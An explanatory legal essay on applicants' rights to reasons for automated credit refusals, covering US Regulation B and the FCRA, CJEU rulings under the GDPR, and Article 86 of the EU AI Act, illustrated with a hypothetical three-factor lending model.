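In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the reasons. The rule, quoted in a thread on a bankers' forum, *Reg B adverse action*, requires lenders to give specific reasons and indicate the principal ones. A lender cannot merely cite its internal standards or tell an applicant that her credit score was too low.

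*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official comments on the rule, sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant may not see what a factor, such as the age of her car, has to do with credit. A lender therefore could not take its reasons from a surrogate model that uses factors its own system ignores.

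The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason or that led to an automatic refusal. But it does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that she has lived at her address too briefly. Our lender could list her payment record, debts and collateral and not mention the limit of two flags.

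Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that rely on a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The CFPB warns that this list does not replace a statement of the reasons for the refusal. If a low score was one cause of the refusal, the factors that lowered the score are indirect causes.

Lenders that use a scoring system can choose how to select their reasons. The comment describes two acceptable methods and allows any other that gives substantially similar results. Both of the described methods compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and select the factors on which she fell furthest below it. One uses the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

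To apply these methods to the loan example, suppose the lender gives one point for each flag an applicant does not have and approves anyone with at least two points. Approved applicants then score two or three, so all of them can serve as the group around the pass mark. The applicant with three flags gets no points, and her shortfalls are:

| Factor | Compared with approved applicants | Compared with all applicants |
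|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 0.998 | 0.950 |
| Debt | 0.953 | 0.500 |
| Collateral | 0.098 | 0.050 |

Both methods rank the missed payment first and the lack of collateral far lower. They give more weight to whatever is unusual about the applicant, as Hart and Honoré thought people do.

The preference matters more for the typical refused applicant, who has high debt and no collateral but has missed no payments. Both methods rank her debt well above her lack of collateral, yet she would have got the loan if she had changed either. The comment does not say how large a shortfall makes a reason "principal", so it is unclear whether the lender could name only the debt. With only three factors, the lender could avoid the problem by naming every flag she has, and the list would still be within the suggested four.

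### The European Union: a right to an explanation

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It also sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

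An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive much more, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The CJEU required the company to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The company must explain even a complex system, and the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary that does not bind the Court, adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them.

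If our lender's letter named only the missed payment, it would probably fail this test, because it would not tell the applicant that the lender had also used her debts and her lack of collateral. The judgment is less strict about what else to include. It suggests that the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result, but it does not specify which changes a company must describe. A lender that disclosed all three factors might therefore satisfy the Court by describing just one of the three possible pairs of changes.

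The judgment does give a purpose for the information, which is to let people express their views on the decision and contest it. Omissions can be judged against that purpose. A lender would defeat it by leaving out a missed payment that the bank had recorded by mistake, even if everything in the lender's letter were true.

The words "actually applied" also mean that a company cannot base its explanation on a surrogate that makes the real procedure look better than it was. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it described to the woman, the company has to explain the difference. It cannot refuse to explain just because the information includes trade secrets or other people's data. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. This outside check applies only if the case reaches the authority or a court.

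The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, but the CJEU has read this condition broadly. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the Court's 2023 judgment in the SCHUFA case treats a credit score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. A scoring agency can therefore owe someone an explanation even when another company turned her down.

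The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even when the decision is not fully automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, lists systems for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

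Article 86 requires the organisation to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It sets no separate standard of accuracy, though a false account could hardly be meaningful. The explanation need not be complete, but the article sets no limit on the number of main elements and no method for choosing them. The lender would still have to decide whether all three flags were main elements.

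Article 86 of the EU AI Act has an application date of 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force, according to the National Law Review. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment. Article 86 is not in those sections, so it formally applies now. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so applicants may struggle to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

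The Council of the EU text also says that the Act covers operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the systems' designs change significantly after that date. It sets a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Under this text, a private lender that keeps an old scoring system unchanged might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, and its applicants would have to rely on the GDPR.
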